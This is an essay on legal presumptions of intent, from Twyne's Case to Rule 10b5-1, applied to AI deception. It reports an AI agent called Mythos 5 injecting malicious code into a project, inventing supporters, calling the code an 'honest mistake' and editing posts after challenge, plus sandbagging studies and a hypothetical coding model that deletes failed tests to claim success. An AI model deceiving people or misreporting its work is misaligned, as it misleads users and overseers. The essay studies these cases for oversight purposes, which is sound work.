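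Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in the AI research. In a much-repeated story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceived him by pretending to be blind. People who retell it seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had trained or instructed the models to underperform, so the result may show only that models do as they are told. In other studies, researchers give a model two conflicting goals in a menacing story and report that it wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver in the same way between two desserts, which would not be alarming.

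The paper is from July 2025, and later work has addressed some of its criticisms. AISI researchers wrote it, and when AISI investigated Mythos 5, it varied the information each model had and reported how often each one attacked. The incident happened on the live internet, so it was not a contrived story.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. They reply that adjusting the standard of evidence to the stakes leads to groupthink and confirmation bias. This is a good answer when the question is what a model did, but a weaker one to a legal presumption, which is openly a rule about who should lose when the facts remain uncertain. A legislature could agree that nobody has shown a model to be scheming and still make its developer bear the risk.

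### Inferring intent from circumstances

Intent can be proved indirectly. Prosecutors would rarely prove it if they needed a confession. Under *Morissette*, jurors could still convict the hunter if they disbelieved him. In a 1973 case, the U.S. Supreme Court recalled that it had once let jurors infer from a man's unexplained presence at an illegal still that he was in the distilling business. But the American cases forbid forcing jurors to infer intent or making the accused disprove it.

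Smith and colleagues explain why the same method is less reliable with models. An observer who knows two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can often work out the third. Jurors see what the accused did and can assume that he has ordinary human desires. An observer of a language model sees what it did but may be unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. In plain conversation, there may be no action to compare with the model's words. AI agents are somewhat easier to judge because they leave a record of actions and their assigned task reveals at least part of their goal.

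Requiring proof of intent has a serious drawback when the suspected deceiver is an AI. Smith and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable schemer would be extremely difficult to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. A strict requirement of proof would therefore tend to clear the most skilful deceivers and catch the clumsy ones. Criminal law accepts a similar drawback with human defendants because it values their liberty highly.

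### Whose liberty?

Under a subjective standard, liability depends on what a person actually thought, while under an objective one it depends on how a reasonable person would have behaved. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required a subjective standard for criminal threats. Prosecutors must show that the speaker had some awareness that his words were threatening. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that people would otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear that a court would make a mistake or that a case would be expensive. She accepted that the requirement would leave some real threats unpunished.

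In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that this reasoning does not cover AI programs. Today's programs have no personal autonomy or political liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter them from speaking. Ayres and Balkin would therefore let courts presume that programs intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions.

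They are right about the program, since presuming a model's intent does not in itself take away anybody's freedom. Developers are different because courts can punish them and the threat of punishment can deter them. If a prosecutor could presume a model's intent and then treat it as an engineer's own, the engineer could go to prison for a state of mind that nobody had proved. *Sandstrom* forbids that, and Ayres and Balkin do not propose it. They would require designers to take reasonable care, and their main examples are defamation and copyright. When only compensation is at stake, developers have a much weaker claim to a subjective standard. Morissette, for example, would have had to pay for the casings whatever he intended.

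Kagan's concern still applies to speech, even in civil cases. A company that fears liability for false statements about politicians might make its model refuse to discuss politicians, and users would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law does not protect a person who knowingly defames a public figure merely because listeners want to hear the statement. That shows listeners' interests give speech no more protection than speakers' interests do, but not that they should give it less when the speaker is a machine.

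### The verdict on Mythos 5

Even someone who insists on proof could find that the Mythos 5 agent tried to mislead. It invented supporters and rewrote posts, which is enough to infer intent without presuming it. Florida's judges treated openness as a sign of innocence, and the agent was not open when another developer challenged it.

The allegation that the model knew it was deceiving a real person would fail. The word "personas" in its summary could have led it to play a part, or changed its belief, as the Qwen instruction apparently changed Gemini's. AISI's edits were the kind of experiment that Smith and colleagues recommend, and the attack continued through all 16 of them, which weakens both explanations. But a trained habit of pressing on with the task, like that of the dog that keeps whining at a sceptical owner, could also produce this persistence. Recklessness would be easier to prove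 than knowledge, though the many runs with no reasoning about harm are evidence against it.

On this view, the evidence proves that the model tried to deceive, but not what it knew. That does not establish its innocence. Anthropic's since-withdrawn claim that its models had thought their targets were simulated also fails this standard of proof. AISI and Anthropic could still restrict or retrain Mythos 5, since neither step requires proving what it knew.

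## How courts presume intent and let the accused rebut it

Civil courts presume bad intent more readily than criminal courts, because the loser usually gives up money or property rather than his liberty. English and American judges have presumed it of debtors for centuries. They later began presuming it of trusted advisers, employers and company insiders.

| Field | Basic fact | Presumed or inferred fact | Usual answer |
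|---|---|---|---|
| Debtors hiding assets | A transfer with suspicious features, such as secrecy | The debtor meant to keep the assets from creditors | A fair price or an honest purpose |
| Job discrimination | The employer rejected a qualified applicant and kept looking | The employer acted because of race, sex or another protected trait | A legitimate reason |
| Undue influence | A relationship of trust and a transaction that calls for explanation | The trusted person abused the trust | Evidence that the other person decided freely |
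| Insider trading | The trader was aware of inside information | The trader acted on it | A commitment to trade that came before the information |

### Badges of fraud

Around 1600, a man named Pierce owed money to several people, including £1,100 to a man named Twyne. He secretly signed a deed giving Twyne all his goods, but he kept the deed, sold some of the goods and put his own mark on the sheep. The gift became known only when an under-sheriff arrived to seize goods for another creditor. As many as a hundred people resisted the officer over several days, threatening to have "the Puddinges oute of his bellye". The story comes from Hawarde's *Les reportes del cases in Camera Stellata, 1593 to 1609*, a lawyer's notes on the Star Chamber, a royal court. Lawyers usually date Twyne's Case to 1601, though Hawarde put the hearing in April 1602.

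The judges fined Pierce and Twyne £200 each and declared that the deed had "all the badges of fraude", meaning the outward signs of fraud. Pierce had given away everything, the deed was backdated, and he had secretly kept both the deed and the use of the goods. The judges' list of seven badges also included the intent to defraud, which the other badges were supposed to prove. They hardly needed the badges in this case, because the scrivener who wrote out the deed testified that its purpose was to cheat the other creditors, and Twyne more or less admitted it.

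Such testimony is rare, so later courts relied on the badges. The modern American list is in the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Voidable Transactions Act* (2014), a model statute for the states. Its eleven factors include a transfer to a relative or other insider, concealment, a threatened lawsuit, an inadequate price and insolvency. Four of them come from Edward Coke, who prosecuted Twyne's Case as attorney general and published his own report of it.

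The Act's official commentary treats these factors as evidence of intent, not as grounds for a presumption, so the creditor still has to prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence. The Act does require courts to presume insolvency when a debtor is generally not paying debts as they fall due, and a party disputing the insolvency then has to prove solvency.

Judges have not always kept to this distinction. According to *The Kansas Uniform Fraudulent Transfer Act*, a law journal article, early English courts treated the badges as raising a rebuttable presumption. An Illinois appeal court took a similar approach in a case summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *A.G. Cullen Construction, Inc. v. Burnham Partners, LLC* (2015). A company had stopped paying the builder of its warehouse, and an associated company began liquidating its assets before an arbitrator ruled for the builder.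 The court found enough badges to presume fraud. A federal decision quoted in *May I See Your Badge(s)?*, a guide by the law firm McLane Middleton, takes a position in between, holding that a single badge may raise only suspicion but several together can be conclusive unless there is clear evidence of a legitimate purpose. The badges are best described as supporting a permissive inference that becomes hard to resist as they accumulate.

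A debtor can rebut the inference by showing that the transaction was genuine. In a 1955 New Mexico case, a daughter transferred all her property to her mother, which showed at least two badges of fraud. The court upheld the transfer because the mother had paid a full price and the daughter had given up possession. Even if a debtor meant to cheat creditors, a buyer who acted in good faith and paid a reasonable price can keep the property.

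The best-known weakness of the badges is that courts apply them inconsistently. American courts once gave them such different weights that the Uniform Law Commission made certain combinations of facts conclusive in a 1918 statute. If an insolvent debtor transferred property for too little, for example, creditors could undo the transfer whatever the debtor had intended. The current Act keeps that rule alongside the list of factors.

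Even where the Act requires intent, that intent need not be dishonest. In *Shapiro v. Wilgus* (1932), a debtor had moved his assets into a company he owned so that he could use a procedure that held off creditors. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that he believed this was fair and lawful, but still held that he had intended to hinder his creditors.

### Job discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The article *Title VII Pretext* points out that a personnel file will rarely contain a note that the company fired someone for a discriminatory reason. In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court therefore set out a procedure for cases that rest on circumstantial evidence.

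Percy Green, a Black mechanic, lost his job at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas during general layoffs in 1964. He believed the company's employment practices were racist and joined a "stall-in", in which protesters stopped their cars across the roads to the plant during the morning rush hour. Police arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The following July, the company advertised for mechanics and rejected Green's application.

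1. **Prima facie case.** Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for an open job, that the company had rejected him, and that it had gone on looking for people with his qualifications. He could show all of this, and the company agreed that his earlier work had been satisfactory. These facts rule out the most common innocent explanations, which are that there was no vacancy or that the applicant couldn't do the work. If an employer offers no explanation at this point, the employee wins.
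2. **Stated reason.** The company then had to give a legitimate reason for rejecting him. It cited his unlawful protests, and the Court held that this was enough.
3. **Pretext.** Green was entitled to show that the stated reason was a cover for discrimination. The most useful evidence would have been white employees who had done something equally serious to the company and kept their jobs. The Court also mentioned the company's earlier treatment of Green and statistics about its workforce.

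The Court sent the case back for a new trial, and Green lost.

Later decisions settled what each step requires. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), a lower court had required the employer to prove its reasons and to show that the people it hired were better qualified. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer only has to explain its reasons clearly. The employee always bears the burden of persuasion, so McDonnell Douglas would not have had to prove that it rejected Green because of the stall-in.

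That left open what happens when the judge does not believe the employer's explanation. Some courts thought the employee should then win automatically. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the trial judge had disbelieved the reasons a halfway house gave for dismissing a Black shift commander, but thought his superiors' hostility might have been personal rather than racial. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the judge could decide for the employer. Once the employer had given a reason, even a false one, the presumption was gone, as under Thayer's theory.

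Some lower courts took this to mean that an employee needed evidence of discrimination beyond the employer's false explanation. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Reeves v Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, had lost his job over allegedly inaccurate attendance records, and he offered substantial evidence that the allegation was false. The Court held that jurors may infer from a false explanation that an employer is covering up discrimination. Together with a prima facie case, a false explanation may be enough for the employee to win, although it does not guarantee it.

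These rulings are consistent. A lie does not prove discrimination, because an employer might lie to hide a personal grudge or a favour to a relative. But an employer with an innocent reason would usually give it, so a false reason is good evidence of discrimination.

Two U.S. Supreme Court justices now doubt that the procedure should survive. Marlean Ames alleged that an Ohio agency had denied her a promotion and demoted her because she is heterosexual. Lower courts rejected her claim because she had not shown "background circumstances" suggesting that the agency discriminated against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees from majority groups do not have to meet this extra requirement. Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, also criticised the three steps themselves.

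Thomas objected that judges had invented the steps without any basis in the statute. Courts mostly use them at summary judgment, where a judge can end a case without a trial if there is no genuine dispute about the facts. An employee at that stage should only have to show such a dispute, but the third step is worded as if the employee must prove pretext. That step also fits badly with cases where the employer had mixed motives, because Title VII lets an employee win if race was one motivating factor, even if the employer's stated reason was also true. Thomas added that courts had found the procedure confusing for fifty years.

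Sandra Sperino, a discrimination scholar quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Two Justices Back Critics of Pretext in Job Discrimination Test*, objects to the second step, where courts give weight to an employer's explanation without requiring full proof of it. *Stripping Title VII Down to Its Bare Essentials* (2025) predicts that, without the three steps, judges would dismiss far fewer cases at summary judgment and more would settle or go to trial. If so, the steps, which were designed to help employees prove a hidden motive, now often lead judges to dismiss their cases before trial.

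The procedure remains in use for now. The Supreme Court declined a challenge to it in January 2026 (*Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation*, Employment Law Worldview, 2026) and also refused to hear a Black career counselor's case that raised the issue (*Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*, Law360). But the federal appeals courts for the Fourth and Tenth Circuits have relaxed their use of the pretext test (*Top Workplace Discrimination Cases for Lawyers to Track in 2026*, Bloomberg Government).

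### Undue influence

Undue influence is the misuse of someone's trust or dependence to get their agreement. If a court finds it, the victim can usually undo the gift or contract. Undue influence tends to happen in private, and the victim may be ill or dead by the time of the trial.

The leading English authority is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals involving wives who had put up their homes to secure their husbands' debts. Lord Nicholls explained when a court may infer undue influence. Suppose an elderly woman lets her nephew manage her money and then signs her house over to him. She must prove that she trusted him with her financial affairs and that the transaction calls for an explanation. The court can then infer that he abused her trust unless he produces evidence to the contrary. Only the evidential burden (the English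 name for the burden of production) moves to him, so she still loses if his evidence leaves the judge undecided.

English law conclusively presumes that solicitors have influence over their clients, doctors over their patients and parents over their young children. A client who challenges a gift to her solicitor therefore does not have to prove that she trusted him. The law does not presume that the solicitor abused his influence, however. The gift must still call for an explanation, and the solicitor may still have one. The presumption of influence does not cover marriage, so a wife has to prove that she relied on her husband in financial matters.

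If the presumption did not require a suspicious transaction, a solicitor might have to justify every Christmas present from a client. Nicholls also thought that a wife's guarantee of her husband's business debts does not ordinarily call for an explanation, since both may depend on the business.

The nephew's best answer would usually be that his aunt had taken independent advice. Nicholls cautioned that such advice is not always enough, because someone can understand exactly what she is giving away and still be acting under another person's influence.

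The rule can be hard on people who have done nothing wrong. In *Hammond v Osborn* (2002), a retired teacher in poor health gave almost £300,000, most of his savings, to a neighbour who had been looking after him. The Court of Appeal set the gift aside without finding that the neighbour had behaved badly. Nobody had made sure that he understood what the gift would do to his finances, so she could not show that he had made it after full and informed thought.

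### Insider trading and the planned sale

An executive who sells shares a week before bad results may have sold because she knew about the results, or because she had university fees to pay. American courts used to disagree about whether her reason mattered. In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), a federal appeals court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had to prove that a trader had used inside information. But the court also held that trading while possessing the information raised a strong inference of use, which the trader could rebut.

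The SEC replaced that approach in 2000 with Rule 10b5-1. A person now trades "on the basis of" inside information if she was aware of it when she bought or sold. The university fees no longer help her, although the government must still prove the other elements of securities fraud. In effect, her awareness counts as use unless she can establish one of the rule's defences.

The defence depends on timing. Suppose that in January, when she knows nothing important that the public doesn't, she instructs her broker in writing to sell 5,000 shares on the first Monday of every month. In April she learns that a major product has failed, and in May the broker sells as instructed. The failure cannot have caused a sale that she arranged in January. A plan like this is much better evidence of why she sold than her own account, because she made the plan before she had anything to hide.

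Under the original rule, however, she could adopt a plan one day, start selling the next, and cancel the plan at any time. Cancelling a sale is not a trade, so the ban on insider trading doesn't apply, even if she cancels because she learned good news.

Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found that insiders' planned sales tended to follow good performance and come before bad. In widely reported figures from an early version of the study, trades under plans beat the market by about 6% over the next six months, compared with about 2% for trades outside plans by colleagues at the same companies. A sale beats the market when the shares then do worse than the market. Insiders who adopted their plans without inside information should not have had this advantage. Executives might have sold after price rises that would have faded anyway, but Jagolinzer also found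 that a substantial share of a random sample of plans began shortly before bad news, and that insiders tended to end their sales plans early when performance was about to improve.

Larcker, Lynch, Quinn and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming the System*, examined more than 20,000 plans and identified three warning signs. The first was a short gap between adopting the plan and the first trade, which was under 30 days in about one plan in seven. The second was a plan that covered only a single trade, as about half did. The third was a first trade before the company announced its results for the quarter in which the insider adopted the plan. Sales under plans with these features preceded much larger price falls than those at similar companies.

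A plan does not protect an insider who already had the information when adopting it. In 2024, a jury convicted Terren Peizer, executive chairman of the health company Ontrak, in the first US criminal insider-trading case based entirely on such plans. After learning that Ontrak's largest customer might leave, he adopted two plans and started selling on the next trading day after adopting each one. Prosecutors said he avoided losses of more than $12.5 million.

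The SEC tightened the defence in December 2022:

- Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and up to 120 if the company has not yet published its results for the quarter. Most other insiders must wait 30 days.
- Directors and officers must certify that they are not aware of inside information when they adopt a plan, and every insider must act in good faith throughout it.
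- Insiders generally cannot run overlapping plans, and they may use only one single-trade plan in any twelve months.
- A change to the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as a new plan, with a new waiting period.
- Companies must disclose each quarter when directors and officers adopt or end plans.

The waiting period makes most inside information useless, since the public will usually have learned it before the first trade. It works less well for secrets that last longer, such as the likely result of a long drug trial. Insiders can still cancel a plan early, although doing so may now cast doubt on their good faith.

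### When presumptions work and how people game them

These methods work best when people seldom do the visible act without the intent that the court infers from it. For example, people who have really given away their sheep do not usually go on marking them as their own, so continued marking suggests that the gift was a sham.

The value of a rebuttal also depends on how easily a guilty defendant could give the same one. A mother who paid full price for her daughter's property can show where the money went. An employer can easily give a reason for its decision, true or not, and the reason is useful because it gives the employee something specific to challenge. An employer might record everybody's minor lapses but act on them only against the people it wants to remove. Comparing how it treated other employees can expose this, but a small firm may have no comparable employees.

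Debtors adapted to the badges of fraud long ago. Coke's list of badges included a statement in the deed that it "was made honestly, truly, and bona fide", presumably because honest people had less need to write that. The Uniform Law Commission no longer regards such statements as significant evidence. A North Carolina statute gives debtors a newer opportunity to adapt, because it adds to the factors whether the debtor made the transfer during legitimate estate or tax planning. This protects ordinary families, but a dishonest debtor can also learn from it what the paperwork should look like.

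In undue influence cases, independent advice can be a mere formality. After *Etridge*, a bank that takes a wife's home as security for her husband's debts can generally protect itself by getting a solicitor to confirm that he has explained the risks to her. The solicitor may also act for the husband. A wife who is afraid of her husband may listen to the explanation, say that she understands and sign anyway.

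Rule 10b5-1 requires the most demanding answer of the four, and insiders still found a way around it. The defence still depends on what the insider knew, but on the day she adopted her trading plan rather than the day she sold, and her knowledge is harder to check than the plan's date. Any one of these sales could have been innocent, and researchers detected the pattern only by comparing thousands of them with later movements in share prices.

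## The view that AI deception should be presumed from conduct

Some legal scholars would extend the civil courts' approach to AI. They argue that if a program's conduct looks purposeful, courts should treat it as intentional without first deciding whether software has a mind. AI researchers have separately proposed ways to infer a system's aims from its behaviour. Together these proposals cover most of what a presumption of deception would need, but they include less on how a developer could rebut it.

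### Presuming the foreseeable consequences

Ayres and Balkin describe two ways the law deals with people and organisations whose thoughts it cannot establish. It can ascribe an intention to them, or it can hold them to a standard of behaviour, such as reasonable care, whatever they were thinking. They propose using both for AI. The law would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and the people behind the programs would have a duty of reasonable care.

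The presumption borrows from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which treats people as intending a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. But Ayres and Balkin's wording is "foreseeable", which covers much more than "substantially certain". Anyone can foresee that a chatbot will sometimes invent a fact and that a reader will believe it. The presumption would treat the chatbot as intending that false belief, and so would count an ordinary error as deception.

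A developer could probably never rebut this presumption. Ayres and Balkin describe ascribed intention as applying "regardless of your intentions", which sounds conclusive. They also believe that today's programs have no intentions in the human sense, so if showing that a program did not intend the result were enough to rebut the presumption, every developer could do it. A developer could therefore dispute only the basic fact, whether the consequence was foreseeable. As with California's rule on rented goods, the word "intent" then has little effect, and the rule is really about causing foreseeable false beliefs.

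Ayres and Balkin's examples hardly use the presumption. If a language model falsely says that someone committed crimes, they would ask whether its designers were negligent, as with a defective product. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbour, a defence for companies that take certain precautions, such as filters that block copied text. A court could decide either case without determining what the program intended. This may be a sensible way to compensate people, but it does not help establish whether a model was deceiving or mistaken.

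### Intent as a way of allocating responsibility

Gervais and Nay do not think that the lack of a mind settles the matter, since courts attribute intent to corporations. They would ask whether treating an AI system's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the legal rule in question. The same conduct could then be intentional in tort but not in criminal law, and responsibility would always rest with the people who built, deployed or used the system. They propose five factors:

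- **Autonomy and initiative.** The system chose strategies that nobody had specified.
- **Goal persistence.** It kept to its objective and adapted when it met obstacles.
- **Inducement of reliance.** Its designers built it to win trust, for example by simulating empathy.
- **Opacity.** Nobody, including its designers, can reconstruct why it acted as it did.
- **Deployment context.** It works in a high-risk field such as healthcare, or with children or other vulnerable people.

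Autonomy and persistence are evidence of what a system was aiming at, but opacity isn't, because a model whose workings are harder to explain is no more likely to have meant to mislead someone. Opacity is a reason for deciding who should lose when nobody can tell whether the system meant to mislead, and deployment context is mostly a reason for caution. A court that counted all five factors together might find intent when an inscrutable chatbot for children had only made a mistake. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors justify attributing intent without establishing it, but people who read that a court had found a chatbot's deception "intentional" could easily miss the distinction.

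They support the factors with two experiments. In one, they asked an AI agent to build a web service with a login system and introduced faults as it worked, including missing software, denied file permissions, network port conflicts and a corrupted configuration. Across fifty trials, the agent almost never just repeated a failed command. In some runs it switched to another programming language. It sometimes gave up, but it never substituted an easier goal. It succeeded more often with all four faults at once than with mild ones, apparently because it then abandoned the failing approach instead of patching it.

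In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence one hundred times. One had instructions to minimise cost, keep its flexibility and obtain the source code. The other had instructions to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. They agreed every time, usually in fewer than half the permitted exchanges. Without being told to bluff, they also invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

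Gervais and Nay caution that the experiments took place in controlled settings, which do not represent all AI systems, and that the results do not establish consciousness or moral agency. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary evaluation with little human steering. Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work. The agent's persistence may show only that it followed its instructions. The invented budgets are more relevant to deception, but bluffing about a budget is common in bargaining, and the agents may have been imitating negotiators. To find out whether the agents were trying to create a false belief, a researcher would have to change the setup and see whether the bluffing stopped.

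### Testing intent by guaranteeing the outcome

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) say that an agent intended an outcome if some other course of action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

To put this in symbols, let π be the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let π′ be another policy it could have followed. U is the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out by its own standards, and E is the expected value, an average over chance events. Y is the outcome in question, and Y(π) is the form it takes when the agent follows π. In the simplest case, the agent intended Y(π) if, for some π′,

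E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at Y(π)]

The full definition allows Y to be a set of outcomes, since an agent may have several reasons that are sufficient only together. It also fixes the outcomes only in particular circumstances, so that an agent does not get credit for lucky outcomes. Neither the outcomes nor the circumstances may include anything unnecessary, which excludes side effects.

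Suppose the man selling the crashed car will get $8,000 if the buyer believes it has never been in an accident and $5,000 if not. Lying has an expected legal cost of $500, and his only alternative is to say nothing.

- **The buyer's belief.** Lying is worth $7,500. If the buyer were going to believe in the clean record anyway, perhaps because a previous owner had vouched for it, saying nothing would bring $8,000. Since 7,500 ≤ 8,000, the seller intended the buyer to believe it.
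- **The brother's belief.** The buyer's brother overhears the lie and believes it too. If only his belief were guaranteed, saying nothing would still bring $5,000. Since 7,500 is more than 5,000, the brother's false belief was a side effect.

The brother's belief remains a side effect even if the seller knew he was listening, so the definition covers what the law calls purpose but not knowledge. It does cover deception used as a means to an end. AISI called Mythos 5's deception a by-product of pursuing its task, but if the model misled the maintainer to get the code approved, then by this definition it intended to mislead him.

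Researchers usually cannot observe a model's utility directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. The researcher guarantees the outcome and checks whether the system changes its behaviour. In CoinRun, a video game, one trained agent seemed to be collecting the coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as before, so it had not intended to get the coin. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised chewing an aspirin, which suggests it had intended to get him to seek help.

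The test can also give a strange answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user to make C-4, because it refused once the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues suggest two better explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4, which is all it was supposed to do. The behavioural version is certain to agree with the original definition only if the system chooses the best policy under every such change, and Ward and colleagues say it is unclear how far language models do.

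The procedure in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) classes an agent as deceptive if it intends to cause another agent's decision and the other agent believes a false statement that the first does not believe. The conditions about belief and truth are needed because an agent can intend to influence someone without deceiving them. The procedure worked in two small artificial examples, where the program could compute what each agent believed, but a language model's beliefs are themselves in dispute.

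### A score for functional intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, would measure how far an AI system behaves like an intentional actor. An evaluator would score it from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **purpose**, or a stable objective
- **foresight** of consequences
- **volition**, meaning action on its own initiative
- **temporal commitment**, or persistence over time
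- **coherence** between means and ends

The average of the five scores places the system at one of five levels, the highest of which starts at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an AI system that drafts and revises commercial contracts for a lawyer with little supervision. They give it about 3.0, just enough for the second-highest level, and suggest that the lawyer should have to approve its key clauses. They also argue that developers can lower a system's score by design, for instance by limiting its memory or the length of its plans.

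They describe this as an unvalidated proposal with provisional thresholds, and warn that a system might behave differently under evaluation than in use. Averaging the scores causes a further problem, because a system with full marks on four dimensions and none for foresight would score 3.2 and still reach the second-highest level.

The score's main limitation as a basis for presuming deception is that it describes a system rather than an act. An honest contract assistant could score as highly as a dishonest one. The score might still help a regulator decide which systems a presumption should cover.

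### When a model says that nothing is real

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes a statement that its surroundings are simulated. In legal terms, this is a permissive inference rather than a presumption, because an evaluator may still decide that the model is sound. The recommendation also limits one excuse, since the model's statement that nothing was real is not enough to defeat the inference.

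They have good reasons to distrust that statement. Mythos 5 made it about a real person, on poor grounds. They also cite an OpenAI figure that a model showed awareness of being in a simulation 0.76% of the time during the company's internal use, so models can make the claim outside tests too. The claim resembles the car seller's testimony that he thought the car had never crashed.

The recommendation is harder to defend when the statement is true, as it usually was when GPT-6 Astra said that its results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues accept that when a model correctly believes this, it is harder to predict what the model would do in a real environment. They still count the attacks, because the attacks were outside the task whether or not the environment was real. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) also treats a model's respect for the limits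 it is given as part of alignment. A contestant who thinks everyone in an exercise is an actor may reasonably expect to hurt nobody, but that belief does not give him permission to leave the exercise. Believing that the environment is fake is a better defence against an accusation of deceiving real people than against one of ignoring limits.

The excuse is also stronger when evidence from outside the model supports it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each one, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and an investigator can read the instructions to confirm this. The word "persona", by contrast, appeared in a summary of Mythos 5's own work.

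### A sample rule

The following rule is only an illustration, which combines these proposals with the civil courts' methods. A regulator would presume that a model had tried to mislead someone it took to be a real person if three basic facts were proved:

1. The model told that person something that contradicts what it wrote or did elsewhere, for example in its chain of thought, its activity logs or its answers to direct questions.
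2. After a challenge, it concealed or altered evidence, or gave a false explanation.
3. The false belief would have helped it complete its task.

The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that one of four innocent explanations was more likely than not.

| Rebuttal | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | The other person knew it was fiction, or the prompt set up a fictional scene | The model's own description of the person as a character |
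| Instruction | The user or developer asked for the false statement | A general instruction to complete the task |
| Reasonable mistake | The model's information supported its belief, and it behaves differently when that information changes | The model's statement that it held the belief |
| Incapacity | The model cannot keep track of what other people believe, or makes the same false statement when it could not mislead anyone | Poor results on unrelated tests |

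If the presumption stood, the developer could not release the model for similar unsupervised work until somebody had investigated and retested it. The developer would owe no damages, and the presumption would not apply to its employees' intent.

The rule follows Morgan's theory, so the developer has to persuade the regulator. Under Thayer's theory, the developer could make the presumption disappear by quoting a line of reasoning in which the model called its target simulated. The rule requires all three basic facts because each has common innocent explanations. For example, people and models contradict themselves when they change their minds, and many honest statements help to complete a task.

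### The rule applied to Mythos 5

Mythos 5 meets all three conditions. It told the maintainer that the malicious code was an "honest mistake" and then tried to add the code again. It edited its earlier posts after an outside developer challenged it. If the maintainer had believed the model, he might have approved the change, which the model was treating as a way to finish the exercise.

Anthropic would struggle to make most of the rebuttals. The maintainer had not agreed to play a part, and in AISI's reruns the model continued the attack even after the investigators replaced "personas" with neutral words. AISI had asked the model to retrieve a piece of data, not to invent supporters. Incapacity is also unlikely, because the model could recognise, when asked, that an attack would do harm.

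The remaining excuse is reasonable mistake. Mythos 5 may well have concluded that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it sometimes argued that the project must be part of the exercise because the two had similar themes, but as Järviniemi and colleagues point out, it had found the project by searching GitHub for those themes. Anthropic would have a stronger case in the software-library incident because of what the instructions said, though the excuse would weaken as signs of a real system accumulated.

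The presumption would therefore stand. Doubt about what Mythos 5 knew would defeat the allegation if the accuser had to prove intent, but here it counts against the developer.

The rule would be unjust to a model that sincerely but foolishly took the maintainer for a fictional character, because it would presume that the model knew it was deceiving a real person. The House of Lords treated the driver in *DPP v Smith* similarly, and Parliament later reversed that rule. The injustice matters much less when the consequence is a delayed release than when it is a murder conviction, but a regulator should not describe the result as a finding that the model knew.

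### Could a reflex satisfy the rule?

The most serious objection is that a model could meet all three conditions out of habit, without trying to make anyone believe anything. The conditions do exclude some simple reflexes. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. It contradicts what it tells other users, but it does not hide anything after being challenged, and the wrong answers do not help it with its task. An opossum that plays dead benefits from the predator's mistake, but it has not contradicted itself or covered anything up.

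A trained habit of covering up would be harder to exclude. Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for finished tasks and penalises it whenever a monitor detects an error. The model might learn to reply "fixed" to every complaint and to delete the failed test from its log. It would meet all three conditions even if it had no representation of what the user believed. The third condition is especially weak here because training tends to preserve whatever earns a reward, so almost any habit that survives training will have helped with some task.

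Thormann suggests distinguishing strategic deception from reflex by checking whether the response adapts to what the listener believes or stays the same whenever the trigger is the same. If the coding model still replies "fixed" to a user who has just watched the test fail, it is probably acting from habit. Ward and colleagues' test would give similar evidence, because a model that was trying to make the user believe the code works has no reason to delete the log if the user already believes it. The sample rule leaves this to the developer under incapacity, which is reasonable because the developer can rerun the model from the same point with a different listener. But a developer might report only the reruns that helped its case, so an outside body should choose them.

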